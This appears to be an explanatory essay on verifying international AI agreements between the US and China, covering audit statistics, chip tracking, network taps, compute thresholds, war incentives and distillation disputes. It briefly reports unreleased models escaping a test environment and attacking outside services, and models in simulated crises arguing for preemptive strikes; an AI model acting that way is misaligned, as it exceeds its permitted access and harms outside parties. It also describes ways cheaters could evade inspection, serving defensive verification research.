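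| Chance of cheating | Cheats caught | Honest states flagged | Chance of cheating after an alarm | Chance of cheating after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 99% | 10% | 34% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 90% | 1% | 83% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 8% | 0.1% |

Reducing false alarms makes an alarm much stronger evidence of cheating, while catching more cheats barely helps. As the last row shows, the better an agreement deters cheating, the more likely any given alarm is to be false. The auditor is most useful when it finds nothing, because a clean result lowers the estimated chance of cheating from 5% to 0.6%.

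If a second audit with the same accuracy also raised an alarm, the 32% would rise to 81%, provided the two audits' errors were independent. Running the same model on the same records would probably repeat the same error, so the second audit should use a different model or a different kind of evidence, such as satellite images or interviews.

An agreement's value depends on how the rivals respond to alarms as well as how accurate the alarms are. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because a state may be punished even if it complies. With the payoffs used earlier and d = 0.9, unbroken cooperation is worth 30 to each side and permanent defection is worth 10. If both sides undergo this audit every period and neither cheats, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19% per period. If any alarm ended cooperation for good, the agreement would be worth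 only about 17 to each side. If an alarm instead suspended cooperation for three periods, the agreement would be worth about 24, and neither side would gain by cheating. A two-period suspension would be slightly too short to deter cheating.

An alarm from a sealed computer is especially hard to resolve, because the evidence for it is secret and the computer has erased its copy. The accusing government cannot show its allies what the auditor found. The accused government may know it is innocent but be unable to prove it without opening the sites it wanted to protect. Published fingerprints would help here too, since they would commit the accused state to producing the same records for a second auditor. If it refuses, its rival could treat the refusal as a breach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the nuclear non-proliferation system presumes guilt in a similar way. That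 presumption can be wrong, as it was when American officials made it about Iraq.

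## How could one state check another's AI development?

Inspecting AI development is harder than inspecting a missile factory in one respect, because forbidden and permitted work can happen on the same machines. A data centre that answers customers' questions today could train a more capable model tomorrow, and the building would look the same from outside. (Training builds or improves a model. Running a finished one is called inference.)

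A 2026 post by a hardware engineering firm, Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, gives three examples of claims that one government might want to prove to another without handing over its models or data:

- These chips are only running models, not training them.
- The model on these chips is a particular one that has passed agreed tests.
- This training run is following the agreed code and data.

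### How inspectors could check each claim

Training a large model divides the work among thousands of chips that must keep exchanging updates to the model's weights, whereas chips that run a finished model send out little more than text. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest using this difference. Inspectors might let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but restrict the group's connection to everything else.

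Limiting how fast a group of AI chips can exchange data with the outside could let the group run models while keeping it from joining a large training run. At 12.5 megabytes a second, with each token of text taking up about 200 bytes once formatted, the group could still send out 62,500 tokens a second. But if a training run needed a terabyte of updates at every step, a single step would take 22 hours. Developers can compress updates, but even with hundredfold compression, 100,000 steps would take two and a half years. Scher and Thiergart think this limit would need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need access to the building, but not to the developer's code.

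Chips that only run models can help build new models. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, and much of the computing goes into running the model. A developer could run the attempts on these chips and update the model elsewhere. AI agents running on the chips could also do AI research. An inspector would therefore want to know which model the chips are running.

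Attestation could identify the model if both sides trusted the hardware. Otherwise, an inspector could rerun a sample of recorded requests on a copy of the approved model and compare the answers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a check that takes less computation because it follows paths through the network instead of rerunning the whole model.

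Checking a training run works in a similar way. The developer saves a snapshot of the model at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. The inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from the snapshot at the start of each, and compares the result with the next snapshot. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a client checks an AI provider this way. The inspector can check each interval separately, so several computers can share the work.

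The repeated result will rarely match exactly, because different machines round numbers differently, so the inspector has to allow some tolerance. A cheater could try to exploit that tolerance. *OVIG* (2026) sets it by measuring how much honest runs vary. A cheater might also invent a plausible record of training that never took place, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists testing for such forgeries as an unsolved problem. A mathematical proof covering the entire run would be stronger evidence, but according to OVIG's survey of the field, such proofs still require too much computation for routine large-scale training.

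### Why inspectors would follow the chips

A government could prove all three claims about its declared data centres while training a forbidden model elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore divides verification into four questions. Has the government described its declared AI work truthfully? Does that work follow the rules? Are the declared data centres doing anything else? Does the government have any data centres or scattered chips that it has not declared?

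The last two questions are about things a government has left out, so inspectors need something they can count. Chips are easier to track than electricity, which has too many other uses, or algorithms and data, which fit on a disk that one person could carry. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, need thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Proposed AI agreements are now usually based on compute, the computing power that these chips supply. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), for example, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training.

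Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many locations, so inspectors might have to watch even fairly small sites. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave.

Future chips might report their own location. A server would send a chip a message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 2 milliseconds must come from less than 300 kilometres away. This would spare governments some inspections, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make another device answer in its place.

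For two other goals, Scher and Thiergart again separate what inspectors could do now from what needs years of research. To check that known chips are not doing a large training run, inspectors could limit connections as described above, but repeating samples of the work would require a data centre that both sides trusted. To check that safety tests were run on the right model, they could use basic versions of sealed hardware soon, but perhaps not versions that would withstand a hostile state. Most of the methods Scher and Thiergart reviewed needed years of development. They stress that more physical access can often make up for missing technology, although it again risks exposing secrets.

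### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* groups the methods into six layers. Each layer could in principle answer all four questions, so one layer could catch what another missed.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of the models, code and data they use | Such features have often failed, and a rival may distrust the manufacturer | Needs research and perhaps new chips |
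| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The most thorough taps need redesigned hardware | Needs research |
| Physical sensors | Meters use power draw and similar signs to estimate how much work the chips did | Small violations disappear in the margin of error | Needs research |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations to inspectors in confidence | A state may tell only a few loyal people | Could start soon |
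| Interviews | Inspectors question staff within agreed limits | Staff may lie convincingly | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on one another | Other countries cannot easily check the findings | Already in use |

The chips' own security features would give the clearest view of what the chips did, but those features have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that held a high certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own security technologies and those of its competitor AMD. Many hardware flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

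Taps and sensors avoid some of these problems, because inspectors can add them to existing chips and the two sides can examine them together. But inspectors have to infer what happened inside a chip from measurements taken outside it. Suppose a data centre with 10,000 chips declares a month of work, and the inspectors' estimate of the total could be wrong by 10%. The operator could use 1,000 chips for secret work all month without the totals looking suspicious.

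The layers that depend on people need no new technology. Developers credited 287 people with contributing to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 50 people, it would be 39%. Real employees do not decide independently, however, and a state can choose loyal staff and watch them. AI could also weaken these layers by taking over more of the work. Developers could train the AI systems that do this work to refuse to help with violations and to report them, though a cheating government could remove that training.

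Interviews and inspections need the other government's consent. *Local detours on a narrow path* points out a precedent in China, where the International Atomic Energy Agency already carries out treaty-based inspections alongside Chinese regulators. The agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services rather than its own inspections, so AI inspectors would probably rely on those services too. Smaller countries could also benefit, since they might trust the United States and China to monitor each other if each had a strong interest in catching the other's violations.

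Combining layers of verification helps only if they can detect the same violation. If a secret training run had a 50% chance of escaping each of three independent layers, its chance of escaping all three would be 12.5%. But three reliable checks on declared data centres would not help find a hidden one.

Researchers in the US and China have begun to work on the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) divide the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and treat them as complementary. They say the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. Judging by the names, interviews would count as oversight, repeated calculations as proof, and taps as infrastructure.

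In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing puts most weight on proof. Developers could keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and use cryptography to show outsiders that something happened without revealing weights or data. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the European Union, the United States and China already require some AI developers to report on their own systems, but argues that these reports cannot replace outside checks.

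### Checking a random sample

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a network tap in enough detail to build one. It sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and would work roughly as follows:

1. The device computes a hash of all the data entering and leaving, and sends only the hashes to the inspecting government.
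2. The operator keeps the original data, including the requests that the models received and the answers they gave.
3. Later, the inspecting government picks some hashes at random. The operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, where neither side can secretly change it or take it away.
4. The facility checks that the data match the hashes, repeats the calculations and reports whether the results agree with the operator's declarations.

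The operator cannot know in advance which records the inspectors will pick, and cannot rewrite a record after the device has sent its hash. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the device sends out, so the operator can confirm that the device is sending hashes and not its secrets. The design does not need a processor that both governments trust, so they do not have to agree on whether to believe an American chipmaker's certificate.

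An operator could still try to smuggle out a message by encoding it in the timing of its data or in unused parts of the network's addressing information. To prevent this, the device would retransmit the data on its own schedule and overwrite those parts with random numbers. Neither side can be allowed to choose these numbers alone, since it could hide a message in them. Instead, each side can commit to a secret number, and then both can reveal their numbers and combine them.

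Sampling is cheap because the number of checks depends on the share of work that breaks the rules, not on the size of the data centre. If that share is p and the inspectors check k random samples, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 1% of the recorded work breaks the rules, 300 samples find a case 95% of the time. Smaller violations need many more.

| Share of work that breaks the rules | Chance that 300 samples find a case | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
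|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

Deterring a violation takes fewer samples than reliably finding it. In the earlier example, a detection probability of 0.11 was enough at a temptation of 5, which would take 12 samples per period against a 1% violation. A temptation of 15 required a probability of 0.67, which would take about 110 samples.

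Honest mistakes complicate this. Suppose one honest record in a thousand fails to match when the facility repeats the calculation, perhaps because of a rounding difference. An honest operator then has a 26% chance of at least one mismatch in 300 samples. If inspectors acted only on two or more mismatches, the chance of a false alarm would fall to 4%, and they would still catch the 1% violation 84% of the time. Repeating a disputed calculation on other machines would help separate errors from cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors respond to ambiguous findings in steps, from asking for an explanation to demanding a temporary shutdown.

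The design has limits that more samples would not remove. It would detect the results of secret work leaving the building, but not the work itself, so guards would have to stop anyone from carrying the results out on a disk. Some valuable results are also tiny. A new training method might fit on one page, which a sample of 300 would almost certainly miss among millions of legitimate answers. Cankaya and colleagues plan to describe further taps on the connections inside the data centre, which could observe the calculations more directly.

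The costs seem manageable at first. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Operators would also have to store the original data. At 200 bytes a token, a service producing a trillion tokens a day would need to store another 200 terabytes each day.

### Pilots and nuclear precedents

Amodo is building a test version of the recalculation method, with taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It is also working on power measurements and on ways to prove that a machine's memory has been erased. The startup Lucid Computing is running tests on racks of Nvidia H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team there tries to defeat the checks, controls the test plan, and publishes its results, including failures.

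These pilots are much smaller than the systems they are meant to monitor. Cankaya and colleagues want their device to work in data centres with 100,000 chips or more. Public research funding has also been small. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2024 programme granted $4.1 million for research on secure devices attached to chips, and funders announced a further $2–10 million for related work in 2025. In August 2026 IFP, an American think tank, proposed a consortium led jointly by government and industry, shared test hardware, and building one fully verifiable data centre. It also recommended that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor other countries' compute without their consent.

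Nuclear weapons inspectors have faced similar problems. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground explosions, which were the tests that required intrusive checks, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. A 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, but neither country ratified it for 16 years, partly because they disagreed about how to measure the size of an explosion. The Americans wanted to place a cable near the bomb and time how fast the shock wave crushed it, while the Soviets preferred to measure the tremors from far away.

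In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union ran the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists took their instruments to the Nevada test site, American scientists took theirs to a Soviet site in Kazakhstan, and each country set off a nuclear explosion for both teams to measure. In 1990 the governments agreed on inspection rules and the treaty came into force. Amodo cites the experiment as a model for AI, along with Project Vela, an American programme that developed ways to detect nuclear explosions from a distance.

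In an AI version, the two governments might install the same taps on a small cluster in each country and invite each side's engineers to try to cheat. They would learn how well the checks worked before depending on them, without having to expose their best models. The comparison is limited because a training run leaves no signal comparable to an underground explosion, which shakes the ground for thousands of kilometres. The nuclear experiment also came 14 years after the treaty it supported, which would be far too slow for AI.

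Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. It makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics, and finds that governments could verify some agreements with existing hardware. However, verification is useful only if the rules cover the dangerous activity.

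### What inspectors could miss

Hidden chips are the most obvious gap. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Watching only these developers would therefore leave most chips unobserved. Inspectors could track new chips from the factory, but someone would also have to trace the millions already in use.

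Even small errors in that count could matter. By one estimate, Nvidia shipped almost 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. If an inventory of that size missed 1% of the chips, and each could perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 manages in training, the 40,000 uncounted chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 72 days. A government would still have to hide the chips, their power supply and their staff. It might build a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites, but few companies know how to do this, and their employees could reveal it.

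Small-scale research is harder to observe even when inspectors know where every chip is. The methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cover thousands of chips running for several months. A team testing a better training method on a few hundred chips would fall below that level. Lowering the level would mean inspecting universities, ordinary companies and eventually home computers. Whistleblowers and spies might hear about such research, but they would have less evidence because it involves fewer people.

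Those small experiments can then weaken a limit on large ones. Governments have often used training compute as a rough measure of risk. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and an American framework for AI exports used 10²⁶, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). About 29,000 chips like those above would need 100 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

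In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably less. Some of them had advanced the frontier. A treaty that prohibited only training runs above 10²⁶ operations would have allowed Anthropic to build most of its 2026 models.

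Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish drew the same conclusion for domestic law, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. He said that much recent progress came from better algorithms, and that the rules didn't cover an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face because their training-compute threshold was 10²⁶ FLOPs. In that incident, in July, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face's. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers.

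A lower threshold would also go out of date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. The job that took 29,000 chips 100 days would then take about 800 chips the same time, too few for the methods described above to detect reliably. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. METR's researchers guessed that the main reason was help from AI itself.

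The disclosure immediately started a debate about treaties. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, backslashN (2026) called it really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because unmonitored chips might already be enough to build dangerous systems. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covered most of its models, and that the strongest might have needed more compute. Nesov guessed that one of them, Claude Fable 5.0, took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If newer methods had made training three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ operations. On these guesses, a limit of that size would still restrict the most capable models, but if efficiency improved sixfold each year, a rival could match Fable 5.0 a year later with less than 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

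McCandlish argues that rules should also consider what models can do and how much AI speeds up research. These are closer to the dangers governments worry about, but harder for an inspector to measure than chips. Compute is still useful as a trigger, since a large declared training run could oblige a developer to submit the model for testing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* accepts that no agreement could keep a particular capability out of reach indefinitely, and suggests watching the frontier closely enough that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before they spread. If governments needed more time, they could also limit chip manufacturing and perhaps restrict costly experiments on algorithms, though such an agreement would require much greater sacrifices.

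## How could AI make agreements harder to reach and keep?

Even after two governments sign an agreement on AI, neither may know how fast the other is improving its models, because inspectors who count chips can miss progress that comes from better algorithms. AI could also make it harder to agree about missiles, borders or trade. It may shift power quickly between states, weaken confidence in nuclear deterrence, and make it easier to fake evidence or copy a competitor's work. Older technologies have caused most of these problems too, and AI worsens some more than others.

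### When one side expects to grow weaker

A state that expects to be much weaker soon may prefer to fight now, even if a peaceful deal would leave both sides better off. Suppose states A and B are dividing something worth 1 in each of two periods, such as the income from a disputed region. A has an 80% chance of winning a war now but only a 20% chance next period, because B is about to acquire a powerful technology. A war costs each side 0.1, and the winner keeps all the income from then on.

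If A fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. If it waits, B can offer it at most all of this period's income, which is 1. Next period B could expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war, so it will insist on at least 0.7 and leave A no more than 0.3. Waiting is worth at most 1.3 to A, so A attacks.

A split of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B in both periods would leave both better off than a war now. A would get 1.6 in total instead of an expected 1.5, and B would get 0.4 instead of 0.3. But in the second period, B could demand 0.7 and threaten war if refused. A can foresee this, and B cannot commit to keeping the original split. This is the commitment problem that Fearon traces to shifts in power.

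The next table changes one number at a time. Peace is possible when waiting could be worth at least as much to A as fighting.

| | A fights now | A waits (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| A's chance of winning falls only to 50% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| War costs each side 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| The shift is only 50% likely to happen | 1.5 | 1.6 |

With the other numbers unchanged, A does no worse by waiting than by fighting now if its chance of winning will stay at 40% or more, if a war would reduce each side's payoff by at least 0.2, or if it thinks the shift is no more than two-thirds likely. Analysts who disagree about whether AI could cause a war mostly disagree about whether these conditions hold.

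### Would a state attack a rival's AI project?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to gain dominance through AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Karl Mueller describes how saboteurs could attack laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power lines or researchers, with methods ranging from missiles to hacking and assassination. Governments have already used or considered nearly all of these methods against countries developing nuclear weapons.

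Most analysts think that a war over AI is unlikely. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged the probability of a preventive war to be low in absolute terms. They found that a state would be more likely to start a war to keep its own monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to stop a rival from getting one. The example above suggests a reason. A state with a monopoly is already strong and knows what it will lose when others catch up, whereas a state that fears a rival's future monopoly has to act on a forecast.

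The danger of war is the most obvious reason for restraint. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. An attack might also fail. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

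Mazarr also doubts that power would shift suddenly. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, and expects new discoveries to take years to turn into factory output. If so, A's chance of winning might fall by a few percentage points each year, and no single year would stand out as the time to attack.

The danger is greater if AI systems start improving their successors very quickly and a rival can see it happening. Rendall and colleagues think a government might then accept some risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They also note that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, over which the United States and China could already go to war.

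Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), for example, describes RAND exercises on how the American government should respond to artificial general intelligence. Participants who thought the first country to get it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. AI models may reason in the same way. In every simulated nuclear crisis with a power shift in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models argued for acting before the balance changed.

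Any technology that changes the balance of power can create this problem, and historians since Thucydides have blamed wars on uneven growth. AI would differ only if it made the shift much faster, leaving the two sides less time to negotiate. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly expect gradual competition rather than a sudden strategic defeat, so for now the belief that would make an attack tempting does not seem widespread in either country.

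### Can a rising state reassure its rival?

In the example, B could prevent the war by convincing A that it would not exploit its new strength. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure other governments if they feared that it would use powerful AI to threaten their survival.

Spending money to show good intentions would not work, because a government that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would gain even more than a sincere one from avoiding a war in the meantime, so it would spend the money just as readily. A public promise is somewhat better, since breaking it could damage the government's reputation. But American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant state might not care what other countries thought of it. Its leaders could also be replaced, or change their minds once they had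 so much power.

A deposit would give B a stronger reason to keep its word. Under the split of 0.8 and 0.2, B can get 0.7 in the second period by breaking its promise but only 0.2 by keeping it, so it would keep the promise if it stood to lose a deposit worth more than 0.5. However, somebody would have to hold the deposit where a much stronger B could not seize it, and Patell and Guest warn that sums that look large today might seem trivial after AI had transformed the economy.

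The United States could also build AI systems that refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty, much like the treaty-following agents described earlier. But anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals, and a system that follows the rule might still help design a successor that does not.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure. China would have reason to attack only if it believed that AI can give one country a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get it, and that the United States would use it to destroy China. If China thought each of these was 50% likely given the ones before, it would put the chance of all three at 12.5%. In the example, A waits unless it is more than two-thirds sure of the shift, or about 44% sure if the shift would leave it with nothing instead of 0.3. Both thresholds are far above 12.5%, so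 even imperfect reassurance could make a difference.

Companies complicate agreements between states. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A commercial breakthrough could therefore alarm the Chinese government even if the US government had nothing to do with it.

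### Progress that leaves few outside signs

In the example, A knows when B will grow stronger, but a real government would have to guess. It can count a rival's planes and missiles, but AI is much harder to count. Rendall and colleagues add that tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two rivals could easily disagree about which was ahead, and each might think it would win a war. Secret hacking makes this worse, because a government may not know that a rival has already broken into its systems.

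Poor information also makes suspicion hard to dispel. Suppose that A is 70% sure that B is close to a breakthrough, just above the point at which it would attack. Its intelligence services search for a secret project and find nothing. If they had a 90% chance of finding a real project, A's suspicion falls to 19% and it does not attack. If they had only a 10% chance, its suspicion falls only to 68% and it still attacks, so B cannot avoid an attack by having no secret project.

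Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their essay for Kreps and colleagues, say that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI are often the same thing, so an inspector checking the military part would also have to look into a country's economic secrets. Nuclear technology is easier to inspect because it has fewer uses and needs facilities that outsiders can recognise.

Two other essays in the collection disagree about whether a faster AI race would be more dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty, because states will misjudge one another while nobody knows how advanced anyone's AI is. A faster and more open race might then be safer than a slow one. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, since it leads companies to neglect safety and security. Kreps's proposal depends on openness, which competitors have reasons to avoid.

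The best reason to doubt that progress will stay hidden is that secrets leak. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, IAPS, an AI policy think tank, expects China to follow American AI projects closely, because American security probably isn't good enough to prevent it. But Beijing might see the evidence and draw the wrong conclusion, because according to IAPS, many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

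AI shares this problem with other technologies that have both civilian and military uses. Volpe puts biotechnology in the same dead zone, and a weapons programme made up mostly of software is also easy to hide. AI differs in that a small team's hidden discovery could affect the whole balance of power.

### Can AI find submarines and stop missiles?

Nuclear deterrence works because a country that strikes first must expect its enemy's surviving forces to strike back. Agreements between nuclear powers rely on this expectation. A government that thought it was about to lose the ability to retaliate might build more weapons, put them on higher alert or refuse to negotiate limits on them.

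In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon disputes some analysts' fears that AI will find the submarines and mobile missile launchers that now survive by hiding, or that it will make missile defences nearly perfect. An attacker would have to destroy every submarine, launcher, bomber and hidden stockpile at nearly the same time, and it could lose a city if a single strike failed. Suppose it had to hit 50 targets, with an independent 99% chance of destroying each. It would destroy all 50 only 61% of the time. At 99.9% per target, it would succeed 95% of the time, but because it could never rehearse the attack, it would have no good way of knowing whether its true chance per target was 99.9% or 99%.

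| Nuclear capability | What AI might do to it | What Fearon thinks the other side could do |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Combine sensor data to find them | Use decoys, or move them to inland waters such as Lake Baikal |
| Mobile launchers and bombers | Track them and guide a simultaneous strike | Add decoys, move at random and keep some bombers in the air |
| Missiles in flight | Guide defences that shoot them all down | Use missiles that change course, or smuggle in small bombs |
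| Command systems | Hack them and block the order to retaliate | Disconnect them from outside networks and use printed random codes |

Some of these countermeasures are already in use or in development. After the United States withdrew from a treaty limiting missile defences, Russia developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to evade them. Ukraine recently smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. Fearon's case against a perfect defence is therefore strong, but several of the countermeasures are alarming. Rivals would struggle to negotiate if they hid small nuclear bombs in one another's cities. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore deterrence could bring an arms race and new risks.

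AI may also make hiding easier. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (MIT Security Studies Program, 2026) quotes a RAND report that advises the American military to use AI in ways that draw on large numbers, deception and resistance to hacking. So far, attackers have found hacking hard to use for strategic purposes. Sulmeyer's *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) explains that they could not predict the effects with confidence or gather enough experts. AI agents could supply the expertise, though attackers would still have trouble predicting the results. Fearon thinks that cyberattacks might even discourage war slightly, because generals could not be sure that their own systems would work.

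### Less time to decide

Even if AI cannot make a first strike succeed, leaders may worry that it can. A large first-strike advantage can rule out every peaceful split, as in the earlier $100 example. Between nuclear powers, though, the advantage matters only to a leader who thinks the other side won't retaliate. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely for this reason. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to attack.

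AI could make a crisis between rival states unfold faster. Rendall and colleagues expect competition to speed up the automation of warfare, and leaders might have to sort through large amounts of AI-generated information under pressure. A country that feared losing its weapons in a surprise attack might let a machine decide when to launch them. The Soviet Union partly automated this decision with a system called "dead hand", and a weaker state that was falling behind might be tempted to copy it. An adversary might trick the AI, and officials might trust its advice too much.

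Haste also undermines verification. A government that thinks it has hours to act will not wait for a second audit, so a false alarm that inspectors could have cleared up in a month might end the agreement.

After Trump and Xi met in China in November 2026, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. The broadcaster VOA reports that neither side put this in a written statement. It also quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, who says China's military wants AI so it can decide faster than its opponents. Liao warns that commanders may come to depend on a machine's recommendations unless governments specify which decisions humans must make. A person given thirty seconds to approve a recommendation would satisfy the presidents' agreement without adding much judgment.

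Faster missiles and new defences could cause the same fears without AI, but AI speeds up decisions as well as weapons. It could also help, because a good system might stay calmer than a frightened official and notice an innocent explanation. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think systems short of superintelligence might overlook things that people grasp intuitively.

### Forged evidence

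Agreements depend on evidence that outsiders will believe, and AI makes convincing forgeries easy to produce. For example, a government might receive a leaked recording in which another state's officials appear to discuss a secret breach of a treaty. Suppose that the state has a 5% chance of cheating, that a genuine leak would follow half of all breaches, and that a forged leak appears 1% of the time when nobody has cheated. The government should then put the chance of a breach at 72%. If forgeries appear 20% of the time instead, it should put the chance at only 12%.

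Because AI can produce convincing forgeries, a cheater can dismiss a real recording as fake. Someone who wants the treaty to fail can also forge evidence against an honest state. Rendall and colleagues note that third parties could use AI for deception too, so a forgery may not come from either signatory.

In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AI could persuade most people of whatever its owner wanted. He thinks it is more likely to make people even more sceptical that anyone can be trusted, which would make it harder for a government to win support at home for anything difficult, including unpopular treaties.

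People forged documents long before AI, and governments rarely rely on a single leak. Inspectors can compare a leak with other evidence, and the digital fingerprints described earlier would expose altered records. But fingerprints cannot help with a private conversation that nobody recorded. So forgery mostly weakens whistleblowing and leaks, which are among the few checks on AI development that could start soon.

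### Distillation and theft

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, has become a major source of distrust between the United States and China. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had used it against their models. According to the legal news site Lawfare, Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, about as many as a busy customer might produce, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to spot.

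The White House made a similar accusation in April, shortly before Trump travelled to Beijing. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, said that distillation let foreign companies appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost, and that it could strip out safeguards (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. According to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), it accused Chinese companies of using distillation to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy,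 according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop.

The next day, China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless, accused the United States of seeking a monopoly, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used them as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry also argued that distillation is a neutral technique and that American developers have disclosed using it extensively on Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026).

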